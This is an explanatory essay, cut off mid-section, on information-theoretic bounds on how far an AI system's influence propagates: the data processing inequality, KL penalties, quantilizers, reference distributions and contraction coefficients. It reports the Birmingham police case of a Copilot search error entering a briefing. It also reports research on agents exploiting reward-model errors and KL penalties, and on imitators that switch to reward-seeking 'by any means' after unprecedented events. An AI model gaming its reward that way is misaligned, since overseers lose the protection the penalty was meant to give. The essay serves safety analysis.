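# Information-theoretic limits on how far an AI system's influence can propagate

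## What it means for an AI system to influence a distant outcome

Information theory is the mathematical study of how much one quantity can reveal about another and how noise affects that amount. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) describes the basic problem as reproducing at one point a message chosen at another. The same mathematics applies to any sequence of events in which one thing affects the next. Most of an AI system's effects on the world occur through such sequences, in which the system produces text or commands, people and programs respond, and other people and programs respond to them. Theorems about noisy channels therefore limit how far the system's influence can propagate.

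A limit on an AI system's influence that follows from the channels around it would hold whatever the system's intentions were. This would be useful for AI safety because many arguments that a system is safe depend on claims about what it is trying to do, which are hard to check.

Suppose a company is considering buying a supplier. An analyst asks an AI system whether the supplier's accounts look sound, and the system answers yes or no. The analyst reads the answer along with much other material and writes a summary. A manager reads the summary and months later, remembering only part of it, votes for or against the purchase. How much of that vote can the system's answer determine?

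In late 2025, West Midlands Police were advising a safety advisory group in Birmingham, a local body that assesses the risks of public events, on whether fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. The force's written report of 24 October cited an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham that never took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that one interviewee told him the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI tool. The chief constable had told him that the force used no AI for the report. So an AI system's error passed through a member of staff into a report and on to a committee.

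Whether it changed anything is much less clear. The group had already decided on 16 October, eight days before the report, to cut the away fans' tickets to zero. But its chair meant the later meeting to consider the matter afresh, and Cooke thought the report's inaccuracies would already have been in the commanders' minds when they settled on their recommendation. In August 2026 the police watchdog for England and Wales, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced that it was investigating a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. According to the IOPC's account of the allegations, the 24 October briefing underpinned the ban, which is hard to reconcile with Cooke's dates.

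An AI system's influence on a distant outcome is the difference its behaviour makes to the outcome's probability distribution. Measuring that difference requires a reference distribution, which gives the probabilities that would hold if the system were absent, idle or acting at random. Finding the system's words at the far end of a path isn't enough to show influence, because the outcome might have been the same without them.

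### The path as a chain of channels

Let X₀ be the system's answer, X₁ the analyst's summary, X₂ what the manager believes and X₃ the vote. Each variable is connected to the next by a channel, which is a rule giving the probability of each output for each input. A channel can represent a telephone line, a tired reader or a market. The sequence is a Markov chain if each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The company's path meets this condition as long as the manager sees nothing of the answer except the summary. If the manager also opens the original answer, X₁ has to include both the answer and the summary.

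The simplest useful channel is the binary symmetric channel, which carries one bit and flips it with a fixed probability δ. If δ is 0.1, the analyst passes on the system's verdict nine times in ten and reverses it one time in ten. A reversal counts as noise whether the analyst misread the verdict or noticed that it was wrong and overruled it.

At each step along the chain, the probability of an output is the sum, over all inputs, of the input's probability times the channel's probability of turning that input into that output. Suppose the system answers yes, and suppose the manager's reading and the eventual vote are binary symmetric channels with δ = 0.1 as well. The summary favours the purchase with probability 0.9. The manager's belief favours it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, where the second term covers the case in which two flips cancel, and the vote favours it with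 probability 0.756. If the system had answered by tossing a fair coin, each of these probabilities would have been 0.5, so in this toy company the yes answer raises the chance of a yes vote from 50 to about 76 percent.

The calculation assumes that only the system differs between the two cases and that everyone downstream reacts by the same rules in both. This assumption can fail if, for example, an analyst with no AI system to consult spends a week on the accounts instead. The channel then changes too, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the system's answer.

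### Optimization at a distance

John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, uses much the same picture, which he calls "optimization at a distance". An optimizer is roughly anything whose presence makes some narrow range of outcomes much more likely. Its direct outputs affect a first layer of variables, which affect a second, and so on until the effects reach the target. For someone planning a party, the target is the party, and the layers could be the state of the world at each moment between now and then.

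Requiring the outcome to be distant excludes trivial cases. Otherwise, one could call a rock an excellent optimizer of whatever it happens to do. But a rock won't tidy a messy room, while a person sometimes will. In a 2022 AXRP podcast interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth remarked that something that optimizes only the centimetre around itself is of little interest until it affects something further away.

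Any goal about a distant outcome can be translated into a goal about present actions by scoring each action by the expected value of the outcome it leads to. One might therefore object that there is no real difference between distant and nearby goals. Wentworth accepts the translation but points out that it only works in one direction, because a goal about one's own actions, such as the rock's, need not correspond to any goal about something far away.

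On AXRP, Wentworth defined distance using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a boundary in a causal graph that separates inside from outside, so that the two interact only through it. When these boundaries are nested, things in the outer layers are further away, in space or in time. Wentworth accepted an objection from the interviewer, Daniel Filan, that the layers can be packed tightly or loosely, so the same separation could count as three units of distance or ten.

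The same goes for counting steps in the company's chain. Adding a clerk who photocopies the summary perfectly puts the vote one step further from the answer without losing any information. Distance can mean the number of intermediate steps, but we can't derive a limit on influence from that number without knowing how noisy each step is.

Influence also depends on direction. Filan imagined a house with one antenna beaming out *The Simpsons* and another beaming out the residents' heart rates. Wentworth replied that one can draw the layers along either beam and will find different information surviving in each. Likewise, an AI system could strongly influence the manager's vote but have no influence on the supplier's other customers, even if both are the same number of steps away.

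### Measuring influence

The discussion below relies mainly on five quantities, and the binary symmetric channel with δ = 0.1 can illustrate all of them.

Entropy is the uncertainty in a variable before anyone observes it:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x))

Entropy is measured in bits. An answer that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit. An answer that is yes nine times in ten is easier to guess, so its entropy is only 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂ 10 ≈ 0.469 bits.

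Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about one variable on learning another, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose the AI system says yes half the time and the analyst reports one answer in ten wrongly. The system's answer has 1 bit of uncertainty before anyone sees the summary. Someone who sees only the summary still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so the summary carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about it. Nearly half the information is lost because the reader does not know which answers are wrong.

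Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of inputs can achieve across a channel. Shannon proved that it is also the highest rate, in bits per use, at which the channel can carry information reliably. For the analyst it is 0.531 bits, since an even mix of yes and no is the best input. This rate applies to long runs. With a suitable code, 1,000 uses can carry somewhat fewer than 531 yes-or-no choices with very little chance of error. A single answer gets through correctly with probability 0.9.

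KL divergence measures how far one distribution departs from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x))

Here P is the actual distribution and Q the reference. When P is the distribution an optimizer produces, the divergence is the number of bits of optimization. If the system always answers yes and the reference is a coin toss, the divergence at the answer is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. At the summary, yes has probability 0.9 against a reference of 0.5, so the divergence is 0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.531 bits. This matches the earlier figure because mutual information is an average of KL divergences, each comparing the distribution of outputs that follow one input with the distribution of outputs overall.

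Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. In the same example, it is 0.5 at the answer, 0.4 at the summary and 0.256 at the vote. If someone sees a single vote and must guess whether the system always says yes or tosses a coin, with both equally likely beforehand, the best guess is right with probability (1 + 0.256)/2, or about 63 percent.

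Both KL divergence and total variation fell between the answer and the summary. The data processing inequality guarantees that neither can rise along such a chain. The contraction coefficient is the largest fraction of either quantity that a given channel can preserve.

The reference can matter as much as the noise. Suppose an idle system leaves a default "no" on the analyst's screen, so the reference answer is always "no". The divergence of "always yes" from "always no" is infinite at the answer, because the reference gives "yes" zero probability. At the summary, it is 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂(1/9) ≈ 2.54 bits. This can exceed the channel's capacity of 0.531 bits because capacity limits how much the choice between answers can show up in the summary, while KL divergence here reflects how improbable a favourable summary would have been under this reference.

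A figure in bits means little unless one knows the baseline it is relative to, and that baseline can be hard to choose. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an essay that compares several ways to quantify optimization, assumes a default distribution, which can represent one's beliefs about the outcome if one does nothing or takes some default action. In the discussion below the essay, one reader replied that finding the default is "the entire problem". To know that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley, for example, one must already know most of what makes getting a taco hard. The choice is often easier for an AI system, because its operators can switch it off or replace its outputs with random ones.

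### Changing, choosing and mattering

Three questions about influence are easily confused: whether the system changes the outcome at all, whether it can choose which outcome occurs, and how much the outcome matters. Information measures apply only to the first two.

KL divergence and total variation measure how much the probability distribution of outcomes changes relative to the reference. If the Birmingham group would have been just as likely to ban the fans after a report without the nonexistent match, the Copilot error had no influence on the ban.

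Mutual information and capacity measure choice, which can be absent even where the change is total. Suppose the company sends every file on which an AI system has commented to an outside auditor, whatever the comment, and sends no other files. The system's involvement then changes the outcome completely, with a total variation of 1. But yes and no lead to the same auditor, so the capacity from the comment to the audit is zero. (Let the system stay silent when it likes, and it gains a full bit of choice.)

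The opposite case is harder to spot. Suppose the system votes yes on suppliers from one country and no on all others, and the two groups are equally large. Over a year, 50 percent of the votes are yes, the same share expected from coin tosses, so comparing the totals shows zero bits of change. Yet each vote depends on the supplier's country. Detecting this kind of influence requires comparing the votes group by group.

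Neither kind of measure reflects what is at stake. A vote on buying the supplier holds at most one bit, and so does a vote on the colour of the canteen walls. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that takes preferences into account. It ranks the outcomes, finds the default probability of doing at least as well as the one that occurred, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tested the idea with two adjacent buttons, one of which brings about the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing the first gets an enormous score and pressing the second a modest one, though both are equally easy to press. Choosing either button is worth the same single bit, so the difference in score comes entirely from what the buttons are wired to.

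Ranks also ignore how much better one outcome is than the next, so the essay discusses measures based on utilities, which are numerical values for outcomes. One measure compares every outcome with the worst one, but it fails because anybody can push the score as low as they like by adding an imaginary catastrophe with zero probability. Another uses a result of Wentworth's that turns utilities into probabilities. It makes each extra unit of utility equal to one extra bit, so doubling every utility doubles the bits, even though the scale is arbitrary. The essay ends without a satisfactory measure.

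Importance has to enter through the choice of which variable to treat as the outcome. Wentworth made a related point about impact on AXRP, saying that people care about effects on large-scale things and not about the rattling of molecules in the air. Reading the system's answer aloud disturbs an astronomical number of molecules, and a KL divergence over all their positions could be huge, but few people would count that as influence worth limiting. They would care about influence on the purchase vote, even though the vote has at most one bit of entropy.

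## Why influence measured in bits cannot grow on the way

In the example of the company deciding whether to buy a supplier, the system's influence fell from 1 bit at its answer to 0.531 bits at the analyst's summary. No analyst could have increased it, as long as they treat a given answer the same way regardless of what produced it. This result is the data processing inequality, and its proof takes a few lines.

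### The inequality and its proof

Let X be what goes into a channel and Y what comes out. The actual world and the reference world each give X a distribution, and the same channel then turns X into Y in both. Write D(X) for the KL divergence of the actual distribution of X from the reference distribution, and D(Y) for that of Y. The inequality is

D(Y) ≤ D(X)

The proof works out the divergence of the pair (X, Y) in two ways. The probability of a pair is the probability of x times the probability of y given x. The ratio of actual to reference probability therefore splits into two factors, and the logarithm turns their product into a sum. Averaging gives the chain rule:

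D(X,Y) = D(X) + D(Y|X)

Here D(Y|X) is the average divergence between the two worlds' distributions of Y for someone who already knows X. One can just as well begin with y:

D(X,Y) = D(Y) + D(X|Y)

The two worlds share the channel, so anyone who knows X expects the same Y in both, and D(Y|X) is zero. Equating the two expressions leaves

D(X) = D(Y) + D(X|Y)

KL divergence is never negative, so D(Y) can't exceed D(X).

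The last equation also gives the exact loss. Take the system that always answers yes, with a coin toss as the reference. In the reference world, the probability that the answer was yes is 0.9 given a favourable summary and 0.1 given an unfavourable one. In the actual world, the answer was yes whatever the summary. The average divergence is therefore 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.469 bits, which is the loss from 1 bit to 0.531 bits.

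Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, explain the inequality by the fact that clean or full data make it easier to tell two distributions apart than noisy or partial data do. An investigator trying to work out whether the system was acting or idle could always add the noise to clean data, so the noisy data can't be more useful.

A step loses no influence when D(X|Y) is zero, which can happen even if the step discards much of its input. If the system picks a typeface at random in both worlds, an analyst who retypes the answer in another typeface destroys information about the original document but none about whether the system was acting.

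The same rule holds for mutual information. If X affects Z only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. The proof in *Information measures*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, again expands one quantity in two ways, this time the information that Y and Z together carry about X.

### Optimizers and untidy rooms

Wentworth applied the inequality to optimizers, using the example of a marble that is equally likely to be in any of a box's 16 slots. Someone turns the box on its side, shakes it and sets it down so that the marble ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side. This halves the number of possibilities twice, from 16 to 4, so it counts as two bits of optimization. KL divergence gives the same figure, because the probability of each remaining slot has risen from 1/16 to 1/4, a factor of 4, and the base-2 logarithm of 4 is 2.

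In Wentworth's picture of optimization at a distance, applying the inequality once per layer shows that the bits of optimization at the target can't exceed the bits at the optimizer's direct outputs. Wentworth left the reference open. It could be uniformly random output, the output of a copy with random weights for a neural network, or the first candidates tried for a search procedure.

The mathematics is old. One reader pointed out that a standard textbook by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas derives the same result and presents it as a version of the second law of thermodynamics for Markov chains. Wentworth owned the book but hadn't made the connection.

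The link to thermodynamics appears when the reference distribution is uniform over N states, because the divergence then equals log₂ N minus the entropy. If the process also keeps a uniform distribution uniform, as shuffling cards does, entropy rises as divergence falls. A sorted pack of 52 cards has a divergence of about 226 bits from a randomly ordered one, and random shuffling cannot increase this divergence.

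### From bits to the probability of one event

For safety, the question is usually how likely some particular bad event has become. Suppose the system's output consists of n binary digits, and take n fair coin tosses as the reference. Every possible output a then has reference probability 2⁻ⁿ. Let E be any event further down the path and let a* be the output that makes E most likely. Then

Q(E) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ × Pr(E | a) ≥ 2⁻ⁿ × Pr(E | a*)

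So no output or random mixture of outputs can make E more than 2ⁿ times as likely as it was under the reference. With ten bits, a system can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most about one in a thousand.

One reader of Wentworth's proof illustrated this with an online game that accepts about 10,000 binary inputs per second. A player has an hour, enough to send 36 million bits, to make something absurd happen, such as every character in the game falling dead at once. Even perfect play can't make the event likely unless random button-pressing would cause it with a probability of at least roughly 2 to the power of minus 36 million. Reacting to the screen doesn't change this limit, since coin tosses would match the player's choices with the same probability.

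Another reader found this trivial, and the whole proof does fit in one sentence: if random output has probability p of matching the system's output, then anything the system brings about would have had at least probability p of happening under random output. This also covers the objection that a few lines of code could start a powerful system, because random typing would very occasionally produce those lines. The bound is loose. A message of 20 characters from a 32-symbol alphabet carries 100 bits, so the bound allows it to make an event up to about 10³⁰ times more likely than random output would. The bound excludes much only for outputs of a few bits or for events that random output would almost never produce.

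KL divergence gives a weaker guarantee than the 2ⁿ bound, which applies to every event separately. KL divergence is an average, so a system can stay within a limit on it while concentrating its influence on a few events.

To see how unevenly, sort all outcomes into those where E happened and those where it didn't. This sorting is itself a channel, so it can't increase the divergence. If E has probability p in the actual world and q under the reference, and the total divergence is D bits, then

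p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D

The part of the left side equal to (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − q)) is never negative, so the inequality survives without it. What remains is p log₂(1/q) − h(p) ≤ D, where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is yes with probability p. Solving for q gives

q ≥ 2^(−(D + h(p))/p)

Polyanskiy and Wu use nearly the same step to show that certain rare events can't be too rare.

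Suppose D = 10 and p = 1/2. Since h(1/2) = 1, q can be as low as 2⁻²², or about one in 4.2 million. A system can come extremely close to this by tossing a coin. On heads it does something that the reference would do once in 4.2 million tries, and on tails it behaves normally. Heads contributes ½ × 21 bits and tails subtracts ½ × 1 bit, for a total of 10. If ten bits were a cap on every outcome, the event would need a reference probability of at least 1 in 2,048.

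The gap widens as the final probability shrinks:

| Bits allowed | Final probability of the event | Lowest starting probability if the bits cap every outcome | Lowest starting probability if the bits are a KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2,048 | about 1 in 4.2 million |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 102,000 | about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁸ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 2¹⁰⁸ |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 107 | about 1 in 277,000 |

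The bottom row is the worrying one because a system that stays within a tenth of a bit of its reference could raise the chance of a disaster from one in 277,000 to one in a hundred, even though a gap that small makes the two sound almost indistinguishable.

This matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce responses that score well with a reward model, a learned stand-in for human approval. Developers often subtract a penalty from that score to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. The penalty is β times the KL divergence from a base policy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) write in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a small KL divergence keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. This is true only if the divergence is small enough for the outcome in question, and the table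 suggests how small that may have to be.

Suppose the reward model greatly overrates a response that the base policy gives with probability q. Giving that response with probability p adds at most β × p × log₂(1/q) to the KL penalty and raises the expected reward by p times the excess reward. The gain outweighs the penalty whenever the excess is larger than β log₂(1/q). If the reward errors have a heavy-tailed distribution, so that enormous errors are rare but not exponentially rare, some responses will always meet this condition. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) concludes that KL penalties don't mitigate reward errors of this kind.

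### Quantilizers

Capping the ratio for every action avoids this weakness. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed an agent called a quantilizer around such a cap. It starts from a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top slice. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent.

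Cutting a distribution down to a tenth of its mass and rescaling makes each surviving action ten times as likely, though an action on the borderline may get a smaller factor, and makes every other action impossible. So no action becomes more than ten times as likely. The probability of any later event is a weighted sum of the action probabilities, so no later event becomes more than ten times as likely either. The same cap therefore holds at every step of a chain, as does the bound on KL divergence. Maximal leakage, a worst-case alternative to mutual information, is also based on ratios.

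Multiplying each event's probability by its harm then gives the result that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports from Taylor's work. The expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on the original distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. This bound holds even if nobody knows beforehand which actions are harmful. Quantilizers also get the most expected utility possible under such a cap, because they give the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows until none is left.

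Quantilizers are closely related to the 2ⁿ bound. The best of 1,024 random draws from a distribution is usually near the top thousandth, and naming one of 1,024 draws takes ten bits. The choice of distribution still matters, though one critic concluded that a quantilizer is practically the same as a perfect optimizer with a tight limit on the length of its strategy, and dismissed the idea because researchers at MIRI had already found such limits unsatisfying. Limiting a system to a few bits makes harm unlikely relative to random strings, which nobody has much reason to trust, whereas a quantilizer can start from the behaviour of careful people.

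The limit on harm still allows a large net loss, though. Suppose half of the things people ordinarily do have large unforeseen benefits and the other half have equally large unforeseen harms, so that people acting normally break even. A quantilizer whose utility function accounts for neither might happen to choose mostly from the harmful half. The theorem still holds, but it only limits harm to ten times the ordinary harm, which was already large and had been offset by the benefits. MIRI lists this among the cases in which quantilizers behave poorly.

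Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, showed that a quantilizer offers the best guarantee when the proxy reward, the imperfect score that the agent optimizes, never underrates an action by more than a known amount. If the proxy can overrate actions only up to a limit but underrate them without limit, either plain imitation or plain optimization has the best guarantee. If it can err without limit in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

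Carey also ran quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor proxies. In one, a hopping robot scored points for leaning forward, and an agent that optimized the score leaned over and fell. Quantilizers had better true performance than agents that optimized the proxy on all three tasks. The 0.01-quantilizer clearly beat imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game. The theorem gave a guarantee only for pinball, so these results give little support for its practical value, although the agents were only learned approximations of true quantilizers.

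Repeated decisions cause a further difficulty because their factors multiply. An agent that picks from the top eighth in each of two separate decisions can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as before, whereas picking from the top eighth of all pairs limits the factor to 8. A trading program might buy or sell one share every minute, with a fair coin as its reference. Each trade is at most twice as likely as under the coin. But if another computer happens to record a million minutes of trades as ones and zeros and run the record as a program, the trader could in principle have written any million-bit program.

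### Choosing the reference

The inequality holds for any reference distribution, which makes it easier to prove but harder to use. Several readers challenged Wentworth on this. When a player walks away from an online game, for example, the character stands still instead of responding to random button presses. Any key press has infinite divergence from that idle reference, like the "yes" measured against a default "no" in the company, so the theorem puts no finite limit on the divergence further away.

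The 2ⁿ bound also disappears, as it should, because one press of a launch button can turn an event that would never have happened into a near certainty. A noisy step may make the divergence finite again, as the analyst's errors did in the company, but the protection then comes entirely from the noise, not from the size of the output.

Choosing a reference that is idle 99.9 percent of the time and random otherwise keeps the numbers finite, and adds only about ten bits to the figure for fully random output. But it also changes the claim, because the bound now compares the system with a machine that occasionally presses random buttons, which might itself be dangerous. Another reader suggested comparing a skilled player with an instinctive one, perhaps built from statistics on which buttons players tend to press after which others. That is closer to what people mean by optimization, but someone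 would have to build and defend the model.

Wentworth agreed with a reader that the question of where the reference comes from is outside the theorem's scope, much like the question of where the probabilities in statistical mechanics come from. This seems right as a defence of the theorem, but it is less help to anyone making a safety argument, who needs a reference under which the bad event is known to be rare.

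Sliding a bell curve far to one side without changing its width can produce a huge KL divergence from the original, yet the outcomes are no more concentrated than before. The reader who pointed this out doubted that such a shift should be called optimization. With a uniform reference, the problem goes away, because divergence then measures only concentration. For measuring influence, the shift isn't a problem, because a system that moves the whole distribution of house prices has influenced house prices.

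In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one commenter objected that if optimization is measured relative to an observer's beliefs, it disappears as the observer learns more. Someone who understood an optimizer completely would never be surprised by its results, so "if you know everything, then nothing ever will be an optimizer". Another commenter answered that the measure is how surprising the result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present, which doesn't depend on how well one knows the optimizer. This answer works as long as one can describe the world without the optimizer, which brings back the problem of the reference.

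Quantilizers face the same problem in a practical form. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the starting distribution to a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is almost certainly fine, even for someone who can't vouch for any individual apple. But this leaves open where trusted distributions come from and how anyone would estimate their expected harm. Designers may also be tempted to pick from a narrower slice of the distribution because doing so seems to improve performance, but narrowing the slice also raises the risk until the system fails, possibly without warning.

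The obvious baseline is a model that imitates trusted people, but Cohen and colleagues found a serious flaw in this approach. KL divergence doesn't obey a triangle inequality, so an agent can be close to a model that is close to a trusted person and still be far from that person. Suppose a human bookkeeper would never delete the accounts, and a model trained to imitate the bookkeeper deletes them once in a thousand opportunities. The bookkeeper's divergence from the model is only 0.0014 bits, so the imitation is excellent by the usual standard. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the bookkeeper is infinite, because it sometimes does what the bookkeeper never would. Capping the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the model's doesn't fix this. A 0.01-quantilizer can make an action up to 100 times as likely as it is under the model, so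 it could delete the accounts one time in ten.

Cohen and colleagues proved that better imitation does surprisingly little to solve this problem, at least for an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more weight to simpler ones. One such hypothesis is that the people will behave as they always have until some unprecedented event occurs, and will then pursue maximum reward by any means. Past data can't count against this hypothesis, because the event hasn't happened yet. If describing the switch takes k extra bits of program, the predictor has to give this hypothesis at least 2⁻ᵏ times the weight of the hypothesis that they never switch. An agent that makes this switch therefore departs from the predictor by at most about k bits over its entire lifetime.

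With more training data, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so k grows, but extremely slowly. Self-driving cars similarly keep encountering road conditions that are absent from their enormous datasets. Cohen and colleagues also trained an agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral 8x7B, a language model from 2023, and found that the agent exploited the model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They called the result bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks a human for help when it is unsure, but the ideal version requires too much computation, and they had no way to test it.

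Limiting total variation doesn't solve the problem either, even though this measure stays finite with an idle reference. A limit of 0.01 lets a system add one percentage point of probability to any outcome, including one that the trusted person would never cause. Cohen and colleagues concluded that such a limit would work badly even with a perfect imitation of that person.

### When the rest of the world reacts differently

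If people downstream treat the same output differently in the two worlds, D(Y|X) is no longer zero, and influence can appear later even if there was none at the output. Suppose the AI system answers yes about the supplier, and a clerk would have typed yes in its absence, so the divergence at the answer is zero. But the analyst trusts the system more than the clerk, and accurately passes on 99 of every 100 of the system's answers and only 90 of every 100 of the clerk's. The divergence at the summary is then 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.1), or about 0.10 bits.

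The chain rule supplies the correction:

D(Y) ≤ D(X) + D(Y|X)

Each step can add as much divergence as there is between how the two worlds handle the same input. If we instead count the system's name as part of its output, the analyst reacts to the name by one fixed rule, and the original inequality holds again. But the clerk never signs with the system's name, so the divergence at the output becomes infinite, which is the same problem that idle references cause.

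One reader wondered whether an optimizer could produce more optimization far away than nearby by influencing what a later optimizer along the path receives. Suppose a variable can take the values 1 to 128, all equally likely, and a later process merges the lower 64 values in groups of four and the upper 64 in groups of two. An optimizer that first confines the variable to the lower half performs one bit of optimization, halving the number of possible values. The later process then leaves 16 possible values instead of the 48 it would have left without the optimizer, which is a reduction by a factor of three.

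The KL divergence stays at exactly one bit despite this apparent growth, because each of the 16 remaining values had probability 1/32 without the optimizer and has probability 1/16 with it. The extra narrowing comes from the later process, which would have merged values even without the optimizer. Wentworth made the same distinction in general terms when replying to the reader. The theorem counts the optimization the optimizer performs and leaves out whatever the environment does by itself.

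It is unclear whether a fixed set of channels can ever describe the world outside an AI system. For example, whether a bacterium divides may depend on what someone does, and then a model with one variable for the bacterium no longer fits. An AI system might also change how another agent makes decisions. A model can sometimes account for this by treating the agent's inner state as a variable with a fixed rule for how it changes. Whether anyone could do this for a whole company or a market is an open question, and the reader who raised these cases thought the theorem addressed only a small part of the problem.

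### Arrows that run backwards

In Wentworth's diagram of the layers, some arrows between intermediate variables pointed back towards the optimizer. The reader who had spotted the second law objected that this could break the proof. Suppose the system's answer goes straight into an archive, which stores it perfectly, and the analyst writes the summary from the archive. If someone wrongly draws the summary as the nearer layer and the archive as the further one, the nearer layer has 0.531 bits and the further one has 1 bit, so influence seems to have grown.

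The channel from summary to archive differs between the two worlds because, by Bayes' rule, what we can infer about the archive from the summary depends on how often the system says yes. Given an unfavourable summary, the archive contains a yes with probability 1 in the world where the system always says yes, but only 0.1 in the world where it tosses a coin.

Wentworth answered that the direction of the arrows shouldn't matter unless someone uses the graph to reason about interventions. A Markov chain is still a Markov chain when reversed, and the layers should form a chain whichever way the arrows run because they are nested Markov blankets. Another reader qualified this by noting that if two variables both point into a third, learning the third makes the other two dependent on each other, so the three don't form a chain.

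The reply is correct for layers that are blankets. In the archive example, the summary isn't one, because the answer reaches the archive without passing through the summary. If a layer screens off everything beyond it from every output that the reference allows, and only the system's outputs differ between the worlds, then the next layer depends on it by the same rule in both worlds and the proof holds. The objector suggested requiring every variable in a layer to come causally after all the variables in the previous layer. This is easier to check on a diagram, but one must also check that no arrow skips a layer.

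## How much influence one noisy step removes

The data processing inequality holds for every channel, even one that copies its input perfectly, so it cannot show how much influence a noisy step removes. The loss of 0.469 bits at the analyst's summary, for example, was for a system that always answers yes, measured against a coin toss. The loss might be smaller for another system or another reference.

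The contraction coefficient of a channel covers all of them by taking the worst case:

η = the largest possible value of D(output) / D(input)

The maximum is over every pair of actual and reference distributions whose divergence is finite and nonzero. So whatever the system does, the output divergence is at most η times the input divergence. This bound is called the strong data processing inequality.

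Each measure of divergence has its own coefficient. This section uses η_TV for total variation, η_KL for KL divergence and η_χ² for chi-squared divergence, which is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / Q(x)

*Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys how the three are related. It also shows that η_KL is the smallest number for which mutual information satisfies I(U;Y) ≤ η_KL × I(U;X) whenever U affects Y only through X.

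### Dobrushin's formula

Nobody could check every pair of distributions, but for total variation there is no need to. In 1956 Roland Dobrushin showed that it is enough to compare single inputs:

η_TV = the largest total variation between the outputs of any two inputs

This follows from running the actual world and the reference world side by side with shared random numbers. If the two input distributions have total variation t, the inputs can be paired so that they agree with probability 1 − t. When the inputs agree, both worlds use the same noise and produce the same output. When they differ, the noise can be chosen so that the outputs differ with probability equal to the total variation between the output distributions for those two inputs, which is at most η_TV. The outputs therefore differ with probability at most η_TV × t. Since the total variation between two distributions can't exceed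 the probability that paired draws from them differ, the total variation between the output distributions is also at most η_TV × t.

The analyst writes a favourable summary with probability 0.9 after a yes and 0.1 after a no, so η_TV is 0.8. In general, a binary symmetric channel that flips its input with probability δ has η_TV = |1 − 2δ|. An analyst who reverses nine verdicts in ten has the same coefficient as one who reverses one in ten, because a reader who knows the reversal rate can reverse every verdict, leaving an average of one in ten wrong.

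### The coefficient for bits

The other two coefficients of the binary symmetric channel are smaller:

η_KL = η_χ² = (1 − 2δ)²

At δ = 0.1 this is 0.64. The square appears because η_KL equals the largest squared correlation between any numerical function of the input and any numerical function of the output. If we score yes as +1 and no as −1, and the system chooses its answer by a fair coin toss, the answer and the summary have a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

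The system that always said yes kept only 0.531 of its one bit, well below 0.64. A larger fraction survives when the influence is weaker. A system that says yes 60 percent of the time is 0.0290 bits from a coin toss, and its summary is 0.0185 bits from one, a ratio of about 0.638. The ratio approaches 0.64 only as the system approaches its reference.

In that limit KL divergence becomes proportional to chi-squared divergence, so η_KL can't be smaller than η_χ². It also can't be larger, because the KL divergence between two distributions is a sum (strictly, an integral) of chi-squared divergences, each comparing the actual distribution with a different mixture of actual and reference. A channel reduces each term to at most η_χ² times its original value, so the same bound holds for the total.

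Dobrushin's coefficient is an upper bound on both, and on the coefficient of every other f-divergence, the family of measures that average a convex function of the ratio between two probabilities. The full ordering is

η_χ² = η_KL ≤ η_TV

Anyone who knows only η_TV can therefore still use it as a safe, though usually loose, limit on the bits. The 60 percent system shifts the probability of a yes by 0.10 at the answer and by 0.08 at the summary, so 0.8 of the shift survives. For small shifts, the number of bits grows with the square of the shift, so about 0.64 of the bits survive.

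### Losing the message altogether

An erasure channel loses the whole message with some probability ε and otherwise delivers it intact, and the receiver can tell which happened. For example, an assistant who loses some of the system's answers but never alters one is an erasure channel.

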